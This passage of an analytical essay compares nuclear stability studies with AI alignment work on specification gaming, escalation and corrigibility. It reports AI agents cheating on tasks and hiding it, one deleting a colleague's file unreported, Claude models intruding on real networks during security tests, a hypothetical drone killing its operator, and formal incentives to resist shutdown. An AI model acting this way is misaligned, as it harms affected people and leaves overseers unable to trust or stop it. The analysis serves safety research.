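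Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, called the threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) and used it to show how a weapon meant to strengthen deterrence could weaken it. His example was a plan to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. They would add little to American retaliation, because a Soviet attack could destroy them on the ground, but they would do great damage if the United States fired first. Soviet leaders would therefore lose more by waiting, which would lower their critical risk, and they would also have more reason to expect an American attack. Ellsberg preferred missile submarines and other forces that could survive an attack, since they leave an opponent little to gain from striking first. In the table, if being struck while holding meant a loss of only 60, the same as when both sides strike, the threshold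 would be 100 per cent.

Schelling wanted to know whether fear could also feed on itself, so that a small chance of attack grew as each side worried about the other's worry. Surprisingly, his first models showed no gradual spiral. He assumed two rational players, each with a known chance of attacking irrationally, and payoffs that made it worth attacking if the other side's chance of attacking was above 50 per cent. When the chance of an irrational attack was 20 per cent on both sides, neither chose to attack, because each could see that the other had no reason to attack out of fear. When it was 80 per cent on one side, both attacked at once.

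The spiral appeared when he gave the players imperfect warning systems. Such a system can miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error usually increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid will act on weaker evidence, so it is more likely to attack because of a seagull. Its opponent sees this and becomes willing to act on weaker evidence too.

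Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 2 per cent plus *k* times the other side's chance. If *k* is less than 1, both settle at 2/(1 − *k*) per cent. That is 4 per cent if *k* is 0.5, and 25 per cent if *k* is 0.92, at which point the government with vulnerable missiles has reason to attack on purpose. If *k* is 1 or more, the chance keeps rising. Schelling found that his own model could also be stable or explosive, depending on the numbers.

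An AI warning aid could change the result in either direction. If it made fewer errors of both kinds, it would weaken the spiral. If its operators let its evidence threshold fall whenever tension rose, they would be building *k* into the software, and engineers on each side could do this without knowing that the other side had done the same.

### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, warned in Foreign Policy (2018) of a "flash war", a military version of the sudden crashes that trading programs have caused in financial markets. Two countries' drones or cyber defences might respond to each other within fractions of a second, and the fighting could spread before any officer understood how it began.

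The best-known flash crash took place on 6 May 2010, when the main American share indices fell by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. American regulators traced it to a mutual fund's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. An automatic safeguard then stopped futures trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

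The comparison holds in one important respect, since most of these programs followed their rules and together produced a result that hardly anyone wanted. However, prosecutors later accused a British trader of contributing to the crash with fraudulent orders. The fund's program was also badly specified because it treated trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales.

The comparison holds less well for the choice between acting and waiting. A trader who distrusts the market can stop trading, and many did that afternoon, which made the fall worse but kept their own losses small. A government that waits may lose the forces it holds back, which is why Schelling's players are tempted to strike. The exchange could also pause all trading, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. As Scharre points out, battlefields have no such circuit breakers,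 and nobody can cancel a missile strike.

A flash war is most plausible among weapons that already respond without orders, such as air defences. It could become nuclear in the way Posen described if it damaged radars or missiles that one side needed for its deterrent. This remains a hypothesis, and Horowitz and colleagues knew of no accidental war, although military accidents have often raised tensions. They think well-designed automation could give leaders more time, but they also expect that the states most afraid of losing their ability to retaliate will accept the riskiest automation. In Schelling's model, those states also have the lowest thresholds for striking first.

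### Johnson's extension to AI

James Johnson, a political scientist at the University of Aberdeen, identifies three causes of inadvertent escalation in Posen's work and asks how AI might affect each. The causes are the security dilemma, the confusion of war, and offensive military plans.

AI could worsen the security dilemma by helping conventional forces find mobile missiles and submarines. Like Geist and Lohn, Johnson thinks the fear of such a search could be dangerous even if the search worked badly. He finds that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often citing outdated or inaccurate figures, and compares this with Cold War fears of a "missile gap". China keeps some of its nuclear and conventional missiles together, so an attack on the conventional ones could look like the start of a disarming strike.

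He expects AI to add to the confusion of war by giving leaders more information than they can check, some of it false. AI could also encourage offensive plans if commanders come to think they could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons.

Johnson also draws on Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder", whose 44 rungs run from minor crises to all-out nuclear war. He thinks AI may create new rungs, or shortcuts between the old ones, and that two governments may each misjudge which rung the other is on. For example, they might agree that sinking a ship is worse than boarding it, but have no shared view of how serious it is to corrupt the software behind a warning satellite.

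Much of this is conjecture, and Johnson admits that information attacks during a nuclear crisis are untested. He also thinks AI could help, for example if better warning systems let China distinguish a conventional attack from a nuclear one. He discusses AI itself only briefly, listing brittleness, opacity, bias, speed and vulnerability as the properties that affect escalation. He does not examine how training produces these properties or how developers might reduce them. Arms controllers have received his work warmly. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of his later book *AI and the Bomb*, called it the most important book on preventing nuclear war in recent years.

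### When aligned systems conflict

Early alignment researchers mostly considered one AI system and one set of human goals. In 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger published a research agenda that sorted problems by how many people delegate a task and how many AI systems carry it out. They argued that researchers had neglected cases with several people and several AI systems. Even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted, the owners might want incompatible things.

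*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, in which systems with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, in which systems with different goals fail to cooperate. It also includes collusion, in which systems cooperate when people want them to compete.

In one of their experiments, they trained one language model to follow American practice and pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another to pull over to the left, which they describe as Indian practice. When the two models had to clear a road together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Each specialised model had learned its rule, and the failure came from combining them. In Posen's account, NATO's air and naval commanders are in a similar position. Each carries out a reasonable order, and inspecting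 any single operation would not reveal the danger.

Hammond and colleagues count an outcome as conflict if some other outcome would have been better for at least one party and worse for none. A nuclear war that begins from mutual fear qualifies, because both sides lose 60 in the table when both could have lost nothing. Overfishing and lawsuits also qualify, though they can happen without anyone being afraid, because the definition doesn't depend on how the parties reached the outcome. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, but warn that greater ability could make conflict worse.

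They also use the flash crash as a case study, classing it under network effects and destabilising dynamics. They class military escalation under destabilising dynamics and conflict. This fits the comparison above, in which markets and wars can have the same kind of feedback loop, but only war gives each side a reason to strike first.

A second difference is communication. The two driving models had the same goal, so either could have announced its move and the other could have relied on that announcement. A frightened government has reason to doubt reassurance, because an attacker would offer it too. Hammond and colleagues include private information and the difficulty of making credible promises among their risk factors, but stability researchers have studied for decades how governments interpret each other's alerts, exercises and silences.

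A state that hits the wrong target normally explains what happened and promises to prevent a repeat. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz point out that this may not work if an AI model caused the failure, because the state may be unable to explain it convincingly or guarantee that it won't recur. Alignment research could directly help diplomats here, since some of its methods aim to explain why a model did what it did.

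Multi-agent models also tend to leave out domestic politics. Johnson gives the example of a 2019 terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir, during a heated election campaign. False stories and doctored images then spread on social media and increased the pressure to retaliate against Pakistan. A leader who has made public threats suffers politically for backing down, and Johnson cites psychological research suggesting that leaders take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. The losses in the table may therefore change during the crisis, whereas researchers who simulate AI agents usually fix the objectives at the start.

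### Tracing the references

The references suggest some borrowing and shared intellectual roots, but Posen's argument is missing where it should appear. Johnson's 157 notes cite Posen, Schelling, Jervis and Kahn, and a few authors from the AI-risk community, such as Matthijs Maas and Allan Dafoe, but no technical paper on alignment.

Hammond and colleagues do cite Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, to support the point that many problems have several workable but incompatible solutions, such as driving on the left or on the right. Game theorists and economists have long shared this part of Schelling's work, and the burglar appears in a different chapter. For the point that small errors can build up in a network, Hammond and colleagues cite research on the flash crash and a 2018 paper by Maas on AI accidents. Maas drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable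 in complex, tightly connected systems. Horowitz and colleagues cite Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, which applies the same theory to nuclear weapons. Some of the resemblance between the fields may therefore come from common sources in game theory and the study of accidents.

Researchers who study AI risk more broadly show clearer signs of borrowing. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) describes automated border patrols that start firing on each other by accident and a prediction system that wrongly warns of an imminent attack. It also mentions the "capability-vulnerability paradox", the idea that the digital technology making an army effective also gives its enemies something to attack. Johnson uses almost the same phrase and credits it to Jacquelyn Schneider, a scholar of international security. Scharre has explained flash war on the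 podcast of 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice to many people who go into AI safety. Listeners who later use the idea may not think to cite anyone.

Fujimoto and Benz cite Johnson, Schelling, and Hammond and colleagues, but not Posen. They use Johnson's article to support a claim about accidents, that several AI models working together could cause cascading failures. Their main evidence on escalation comes from war games played by language models.

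Both fields use sources that explain how sound parts can make a dangerous whole, so alignment researchers did not have to rediscover that general idea. Posen's more specific point, that a successful conventional attack can provoke nuclear war, seems to have barely reached them. Reading Posen would lead an engineer who knows only about cascading failures to do more than test a military planning aid for errors. The engineer would also ask what else the enemy uses its radars for, even when the aid has identified them all correctly.

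## How does specification failure appear in both fields?

In Posen's account of inadvertent escalation, each order makes sense and the danger comes from the combination. A single order can also cause harm if someone follows it literally and produces a result nobody wanted. When an AI system does this, alignment researchers call it specification failure. Armed forces have long had the same problem with soldiers and weapons, and have their own terms for it.

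### A boat race and its score

In specification gaming, a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress, but researchers at OpenAI assumed that a high score would reflect a good race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, reports that their program instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

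When people play, high scores go with good racing because players try to win the race. Training tries a wider range of strategies and keeps whatever scores best. Suppose a boat can hit 30 targets a minute by racing and 45 by circling in a lagoon. Until the program finds the lagoon, it races better as its score rises. After that, a higher score means less racing. Tests run before the program found the lagoon would not have revealed the problem, because the score was still a good guide to racing.

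One repair is to reward progress. DeepMind (2020) explains that rewards along the way can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designer gives every position a value, and the program's reward for each move is the change in value. If the value is the distance covered along the course, a program that circles back to where it began gets no net reward. This works for a race because designers can define progress, but nobody has a similar measure for warning of attacks without making war more likely.

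*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* defines a stand-in objective as safe if no change of strategy can raise the stand-in while lowering the true objective. The paper proves that when a system can choose any strategy, including random mixtures, this holds only if the two objectives rank all strategies identically or one of them is constant. Limiting the system to a finite set of strategies makes other safe pairs possible. When a pair is unsafe, a harmful change of strategy exists, but the theorem does not show that training will find it.

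### Cheating by current models

Today's language models also game their tasks, some far more often than others. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary work, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8 per cent for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

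The low scores show that cheating is not inevitable, but an average over 25 invented office and programming tasks cannot predict how often a model would cheat as a missile-warning aid. The rate also depends on what a model sees other models do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents used it.

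Unlike the boat program, which had only the score to indicate the game's purpose, these language models can usually describe the purpose of their task. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that most would not admit it afterwards (The Next Web, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A clearer statement of the goal would have helped the boat program, but it may not be enough for a system that can already describe the goal and has learned to put the score first.

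### Smith and the rising moon

A specification can also fail when no optimizer is searching for its gaps, as when an American warning system reported the rising moon as a Soviet attack in 1960. The officers who met to assess the threat doubted the warning, partly because international tension was fairly low and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York.

Smith (1985) asked in *The Limits of Correctness* whether better software engineering could have prevented the alarm. He was speaking in Budapest to a congress of physicians campaigning against nuclear war. The Pentagon had spent millions of dollars on methods for proving that a program meets its specification, but Smith argued that even a perfect proof would not have prevented it.

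His example was a program that factors numbers. The specification requires two numbers whose product is the original number. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. The programmer then adds that neither answer may be 1, and the program returns −1 and −14. In both cases, the proof that the program meets its specification is valid, but the programmer has failed to specify what they wanted.

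Smith thought computer scientists should call such a proof one of "relative consistency" rather than "correctness", because it compares two descriptions that people have written. Both descriptions rest on a model, a simplified picture of the world, which the proof does not test. If the model left out the moon, even a flawless program would have raised the same alarm.

He also asked whose intention a correct program should satisfy. The people want peace, the president takes this to mean a strong defence, and the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. Several steps later, a technician has to write a program that responds differently to two volts and four volts on a wire. The technician may do this perfectly even if somebody higher up has made a mistake. Alignment researchers have a similar problem when a company, its customer and the public want different things from the same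 model.

A simplified model does not always lead to failure, since all engineers use them and most bridges stand. Smith accepted that verification was useful, because it makes designers spell out their assumptions, and that people trust most programs because they have worked well in use. But like Parnas, he pointed out that nobody could give a missile shield a realistic trial, and that a simulation would rest on the designers' own assumptions about the world. Wiener had raised a related worry about machines that learn from war games. Smith based an arms control proposal on his argument about specifications. He suggested using treaty negotiations to slow weapons down, so that people would have time to notice what a model had left out.

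Machine learning makes part of Smith's argument more urgent. His factoring program produced a useless answer by chance, but training selects for whatever scores best, so exploiting an otherwise harmless gap in the objective can become the system's main strategy. Training on examples still requires a model of the world, because somebody chooses the examples and may leave out the moon.

### Body counts and commander's intent

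The best-known military case, the use of body counts in the Vietnam War, involved no computers. The war had no front line to track, so American commanders measured progress largely by counting enemy dead. They hoped to kill soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, and a high count could help an officer's career. During Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, one division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters but captured only 748 weapons. An Army inspector later estimated that the operation might have caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

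Some units invented bodies, and others counted dead civilians as fighters. For his 1977 book *The War Managers*, the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam. Of those who replied, 61 per cent said the body count was often inflated, and only 2 per cent considered it a valid measure of progress. Even an accurate count would have been misleading, because the communist forces started much of the fighting and could limit their losses by withdrawing. Better auditing would have dealt with the false reports, but the army would still have been using the wrong measure.

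Alignment researchers often discuss such cases under Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. Soldiers learn about the same danger through the concept of commander's intent. American and allied doctrine tells commanders to state an operation's purpose and the result it should achieve, as well as the tasks. For example, a company ordered to hold a bridge so that the enemy cannot cross the river should move if the enemy starts crossing at a ford.

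Smith also used the example of a soldier going to war. Armies expect soldiers to interpret their orders, and may court-martial one who obeys an order to murder civilians. They rely on soldiers' judgement to cover what the orders leave out, and Smith doubted that anyone knew how to build such judgement into a machine. Language models can now interpret the purpose of an instruction far better than any program could in 1985, so the debate today is more about whether they will act on that purpose reliably.

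The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons applies the idea to machines by requiring designers to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning uses of force that damage people or objects the operators did not mean to attack. The definition also covers excessive harm to bystanders, judged partly by the commander's intent. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, devotes a chapter to such engagements. An alignment researcher would recognise the standard, because it compares what a system did with what people meant it to do. But the definition classifies events by their result, so an unintended engagement may come from a broken sensor, a hacker or a bad specification, and only the last is a specification failure.

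### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence, the aircraft met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew followed their rules for self-defence.

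American and British investigators described the cause differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to a failure in the Tornado's transponder, which should have identified the aircraft as friendly. The British inquiry also listed that failure, but Caplin (2004), a defence minister, told Parliament that the contributory factors included the wide criteria in the Patriot's software and weak rules of engagement. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been limited to the much narrower threat from Iraq. A working transponder would probably have saved this aircraft, but narrower criteria might also have protected others whose transponders failed.

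Two days later, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that had locked on to it, and the following week a Patriot missile struck a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust it, an automation bias that their training encouraged. Relying on automation suited a heavy missile attack, when crews would have little time to think. But the Patriots faced only nine ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that there were about 4,000 friendly objects for every enemy one.

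It still judged the missile defence a substantial success, because the Patriots almost certainly stopped all nine missiles. The error rate was two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about 0.005 per cent, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that friendly aircraft accounted for 18 per cent of Patriot engagements, which matches two aircraft and nine missiles.

### One rule in two skies

A weapon can meet its requirement and still become far more dangerous to its own side. Suppose an air-defence rule must hit 90 per cent of hostile tracks (objects the radar follows) and at most 5 per cent of friendly ones. The first two rows of the table show a rule that performs at exactly these rates. The third row tightens the limit on friendly tracks to 0.25 per cent.

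| Tracks and limit | Hostile tracks hit | Friendly tracks hit | Friendly share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 hostile, 5 friendly; 5% limit | 85.5 | 0.25 | 0.3% |
| 5 hostile, 95 friendly; 5% limit | 4.5 | 4.75 | 51% |
| 5 hostile, 95 friendly; 0.25% limit | 4.5 | 0.24 | 5% |

The distribution shift is the change in the mix of tracks between the first row and the second. The rule distinguishes friend from enemy as well as it did before, so the whole rise in friendly hits, from 0.25 to 4.75, comes from having 19 times as many friendly tracks.

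The 5 per cent limit is the bad requirement, because it allows a battery to shoot down one in every 20 friendly aircraft it tracks. This is true in both skies, but few people would notice it with only five friendly aircraft present. At that rate, the Patriots of 2003 would have shot down about 2,000 aircraft. If commanders could accept one friendly aircraft among every 20 aircraft hit, they would need the much stricter limit in the third row.

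The two causes multiply, so the losses can't be split evenly between them. Either restoring the old mix or tightening the limit would cut friendly hits to about a quarter of an aircraft. The causes need different remedies, however. Testers can discover the shift by counting what flies in the area, but only commanders can decide how many friendly losses they would accept to stop a missile.

A different kind of shift would make the rule fail its specification. If friendly pilots in the new area descended steeply, like missiles, the rule might hit 10 per cent of them, or 9.5 aircraft. A test under local conditions would catch this problem, but it would miss the failure in the second row, where the rule meets its specification. The Tornado case involved both kinds of shift, since the sky was full of friendly aircraft and the Tornado's descent towards its base looked like an attack.

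Some security researchers now look for the causes of such accidents in design. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software. If operators can comment only during final tests, their feedback comes too late to change the basic design. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report on autonomous weapons, calls brittleness and opacity "design problems, not operator problems" and proposes that the military certify systems before it awards contracts. Alignment research similarly places much of the responsibility on choices that developers make before anyone uses the system.

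### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing and operations, told a London conference about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone's operator sometimes refused permission to strike, which kept it from earning points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to give orders.

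Newspapers around the world reported Hamilton's story as a real simulation. The Air Force denied having run one, and Hamilton said he had misspoken. The story was a thought experiment from outside the military, although he still considered the outcome plausible. It therefore provides no evidence about how any drone behaves, but it shows that an idea had passed between the fields. Alignment researchers had for years used the stock example of a system that removes the person keeping it from its reward, and a military audience heard that example with no source cited.

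The story's scoring rule is also easy to improve, but as in Smith's factoring example, the correction would remove one bad answer and leave others. If the designers awarded points only for strikes that the operator had approved, the drone would gain nothing by killing the operator. But it could still gain by getting more approvals, for example by showing the operator pictures that made a doubtful target look certain.

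### Models that left their test environment

In four cases that Anthropic reported in 2026, its Claude models entered outside organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The company had asked the models to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. The instructions also did not limit where the models could look.

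Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. The models had acted on false information that the company gave them. In September Anthropic revised this view, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers had re-run the most serious case from several points, varying the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise a real system.

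An alignment researcher would call the instructions a poor specification, because they named a goal but set no boundaries, and the open connection a distribution shift, because the testers had planned for a sealed environment. Neither problem explains why a model would discount good evidence or keep going when it might cause harm. Anthropic calls these behaviors biased reasoning and recklessness, and classifies both as misalignment. They could come from a specification failure in training, if training rewarded models for finishing tasks whatever the consequences. But Anthropic found no single cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common during the training runs it examined.

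A stability researcher would first ask who had ordered what. Anthropic ordered an attack on an invented target and the models hit real ones, so the Pentagon's term "unintended engagement" fits well, although no armed force was involved. In escalation terms, the intrusions were accidental rather than inadvertent, because nobody at the company had decided to act against the organisations affected. The researcher would then ask how an intrusion looked to the network's owner, who could not see the model's instructions or reasoning and would find only that someone had broken in.

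The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed anything. If a model had entered a defence ministry's network during the crisis over the strait, and the ministry had noticed, its government might have had only hours to decide whether a rival was responsible. Anthropic could not have told the government in time. The company did not discover the earliest of the four incidents, which took place in January 2026, until August.

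## How does each field keep a dangerous system both usable and stoppable?

A badly specified system does less harm if people can stop it in time, but a system that is easy to stop may fail when its owners need it. Governments have faced this problem since they first kept nuclear weapons on alert. Alignment researchers face a version of it when they try to build AI systems that let people switch them off.

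### The always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver set out the problem in his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*. Political leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when the proper authority orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and never to explode by accident or without that authority. Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. Insiders speak of the "always/never rule", according to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*.

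Feaver (2017) explained to a Senate committee in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* why leaders can't simply put safety first. If a first strike could leave a country's weapons unusable, its enemy has the incentive to strike early that Schelling described. A weakness on the "always" side, the requirement that weapons work whenever leaders order their use, can therefore help cause a war.

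Engineers have avoided much of the trade-off between keeping nuclear weapons usable and preventing accidental explosions. The American standard allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a premature nuclear explosion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a fire or plane crash. A barrier isolates the parts needed for an explosion, and one of its switches unlocks only after a person enters a particular pattern of pulses, which lightning is very unlikely to imitate. Another component fails early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the barrier gives way. This barely reduces the weapon's usefulness, because nobody needs it to work while it is burning. The trade-off is much harder in war, because a crew that has lost contact with its leaders may need either to fire or to hold fire.

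### Locks, second keys and delegated authority

A permissive action link is a switch that prevents a crew from arming or launching a weapon until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these switches for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. They make unauthorised use less likely, but they also prevent a crew without the code from obeying a genuine order. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, later said that Strategic Air Command had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that crews would always have them. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile. If Blair was right, this illustrates Feaver's "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to find workarounds that their superiors don't know about.

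The two-person rule requires at least two vetted people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, each able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised action. Launch crews also need two people to agree that an order is valid. Suppose each officer has a 1 per cent chance of accepting a false order and a 1 per cent chance of rejecting a real one. If both must agree, the chance that they act on a false order falls to 0.01 per cent, but the chance that they fail to carry out a real one rises to about 2 per cent. If either can act alone, the two figures swap. These figures assume that the officers err independently, which is doubtful if both are looking at the same faulty screen.

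Delegated launch authority favours "always". Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* describes 1950s instructions in which President Eisenhower authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons if there was no time to consult him. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority at some point before the late 1970s. An enemy could no longer disarm the country by killing its president. But each commander needed the means to issue a launch order that looked valid to everyone below, so the arrangement depended on the commander's integrity. General Curtis LeMay told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them gathering for an attack. Feaver and Geers therefore count civilian control as a third demand, alongside "always" and "never".

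Officials also have to write delegated orders before the crisis, so the orders can suffer from specification failure. A plan in force in 1968 called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China in some circumstances if the president was dead or missing. President Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of the two countries, and answering a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

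These measures change how much evidence or agreement a launch requires but don't improve the evidence, so they mostly reduce one error by increasing the other. Feaver prefers reforms that give leaders more time and better advice, which can reduce both errors. Even those can backfire if they leave the weapons unusable in a crisis. Giles David Arceneaux argues that states which delegate early in a crisis endanger strategic stability, so favouring "always" may harm both sides.

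### The shutdown button

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off without resisting. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) adds that such a system must not deceive its programmers, should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must keep any new systems it builds under the programmers' control. This is difficult to achieve because a system designed to maximise a score can usually score more by continuing to run, which gives it an incentive to prevent its own shutdown even if nobody designed it to preserve itself.

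One simple remedy is to reward the system for shutting down when someone presses a button. Suppose the system's work is worth 10 points, the button has a 50 per cent chance of being pressed, and the system loses 1 point if it blocks the button. If shutting down earns 2 points, the system averages 6 by leaving the button alone and gets 9 by blocking it, so the low reward leads to a "never" failure, in which people can't stop the system. If shutting down earns 20, the system averages 15 by leaving the button alone but can get 20 by causing the press itself, which leads to an "always" failure, in which the system stops when people need it. Only a reward of about 10 avoids both failures, and the right figure changes as the system's prospects change.

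Soares and colleagues therefore examined a rule that adjusts the reward automatically. If someone presses the button, the system receives the reward it would have expected had nobody pressed it. This removes the simple incentives to block or press the button, but it creates other problems. One is that the system will not give up even a tiny amount of reward to make sure that machines it builds obey the button, because the rule compensates it fully in any case.

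The system can also raise its expected score by causing the button to be pressed when there is bad news. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a system earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and the expected score without a press becomes 10. The rule gives the system the same score after a press, so its expected score rises to 10 even though the coin's odds haven't changed. Soares and colleagues found no rule that met all their requirements, and *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) still described corrigibility as an open problem.

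### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is designed to do what its human wants but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human judges well, the robot can infer from being switched off that the act would have been harmful, so it has a reason not to disable the switch.

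Suppose an act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. Deferring to a perfect judge, who allows the good act and blocks the bad one, yields 6. If the judge is wrong about one in five good acts and one in five bad acts, deferring yields 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 3.2.

| | Judge allows the act | Judge blocks the act |
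|---|---|---|
| **Good act (+10)** | 48% | 12% ("always" failure) |
| **Bad act (−20)** | 8% ("never" failure) | 32% |

The "always" failures lowered the average by 1.2 points and the "never" failures by 1.6, which accounts for the fall from 6 to 3.2. If a bad act lost 1,000 points instead of 20, the same judge would produce an average loss of about 75. A stricter judge, who blocked half the good acts but allowed only one bad act in a thousand, would raise the average to 2.6, though "always" failures would rise from 12 to 30 per cent. Designers of nuclear safeguards accept a similar trade-off when they require a second officer.

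The robot's willingness to defer also depends on how confident it is that the act is good. If it puts the chance at 90 per cent, acting at once is worth 7, and deferring to the judge who errs one time in five is worth 6.8. The robot now does better by ignoring the switch, although the judge is no worse than before. Ignoring the switch is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly confident will ignore a competent adult for the same reason. They conclude that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. This closely resembles Feaver's dilemma.

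*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a system that must stop whenever a person orders it to. Even such a system may escape control if it can avoid situations where people can give that order.

The game also assumes that switching off is harmless and worth exactly 0. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes a stricter standard, "shutdown instructability", which requires that shutting down never does harm. A nuclear deterrent can't meet this standard, because an enemy that learns the weapons are off may attack. An air-defence battery can't meet it during a raid either. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires a system to accept shutdown only in specified circumstances, and allows it to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. This approach is closer to Feaver's view that the right balance between "always"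 and "never" changes with politics and technology.

### Accidents in organisations and flaws in models

In both formal models, the danger comes from one system's objective, and its programmers are ready to press the button. Charles Perrow, whose theory of accidents Maas drew on, saw danger in the way a system's parts interact. In some systems, small faults combine in ways that operators can't understand at the time, and the parts are so closely connected that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow called the resulting disasters "normal accidents" because he thought such systems made them inevitable. The more optimistic high-reliability theorists replied that good design, training and backup equipment could make even hazardous technology extremely safe.

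Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, reports that Sagan found all the features of an accident-prone organisation. For example, safety competed with other goals. In the 1970s, the Air Force resisted new safety devices for its warheads because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons. Borrie also describes a 1961 accident in which a bomber released two nuclear bombs over North Carolina, and a single low-voltage switch prevented one of them from exploding.

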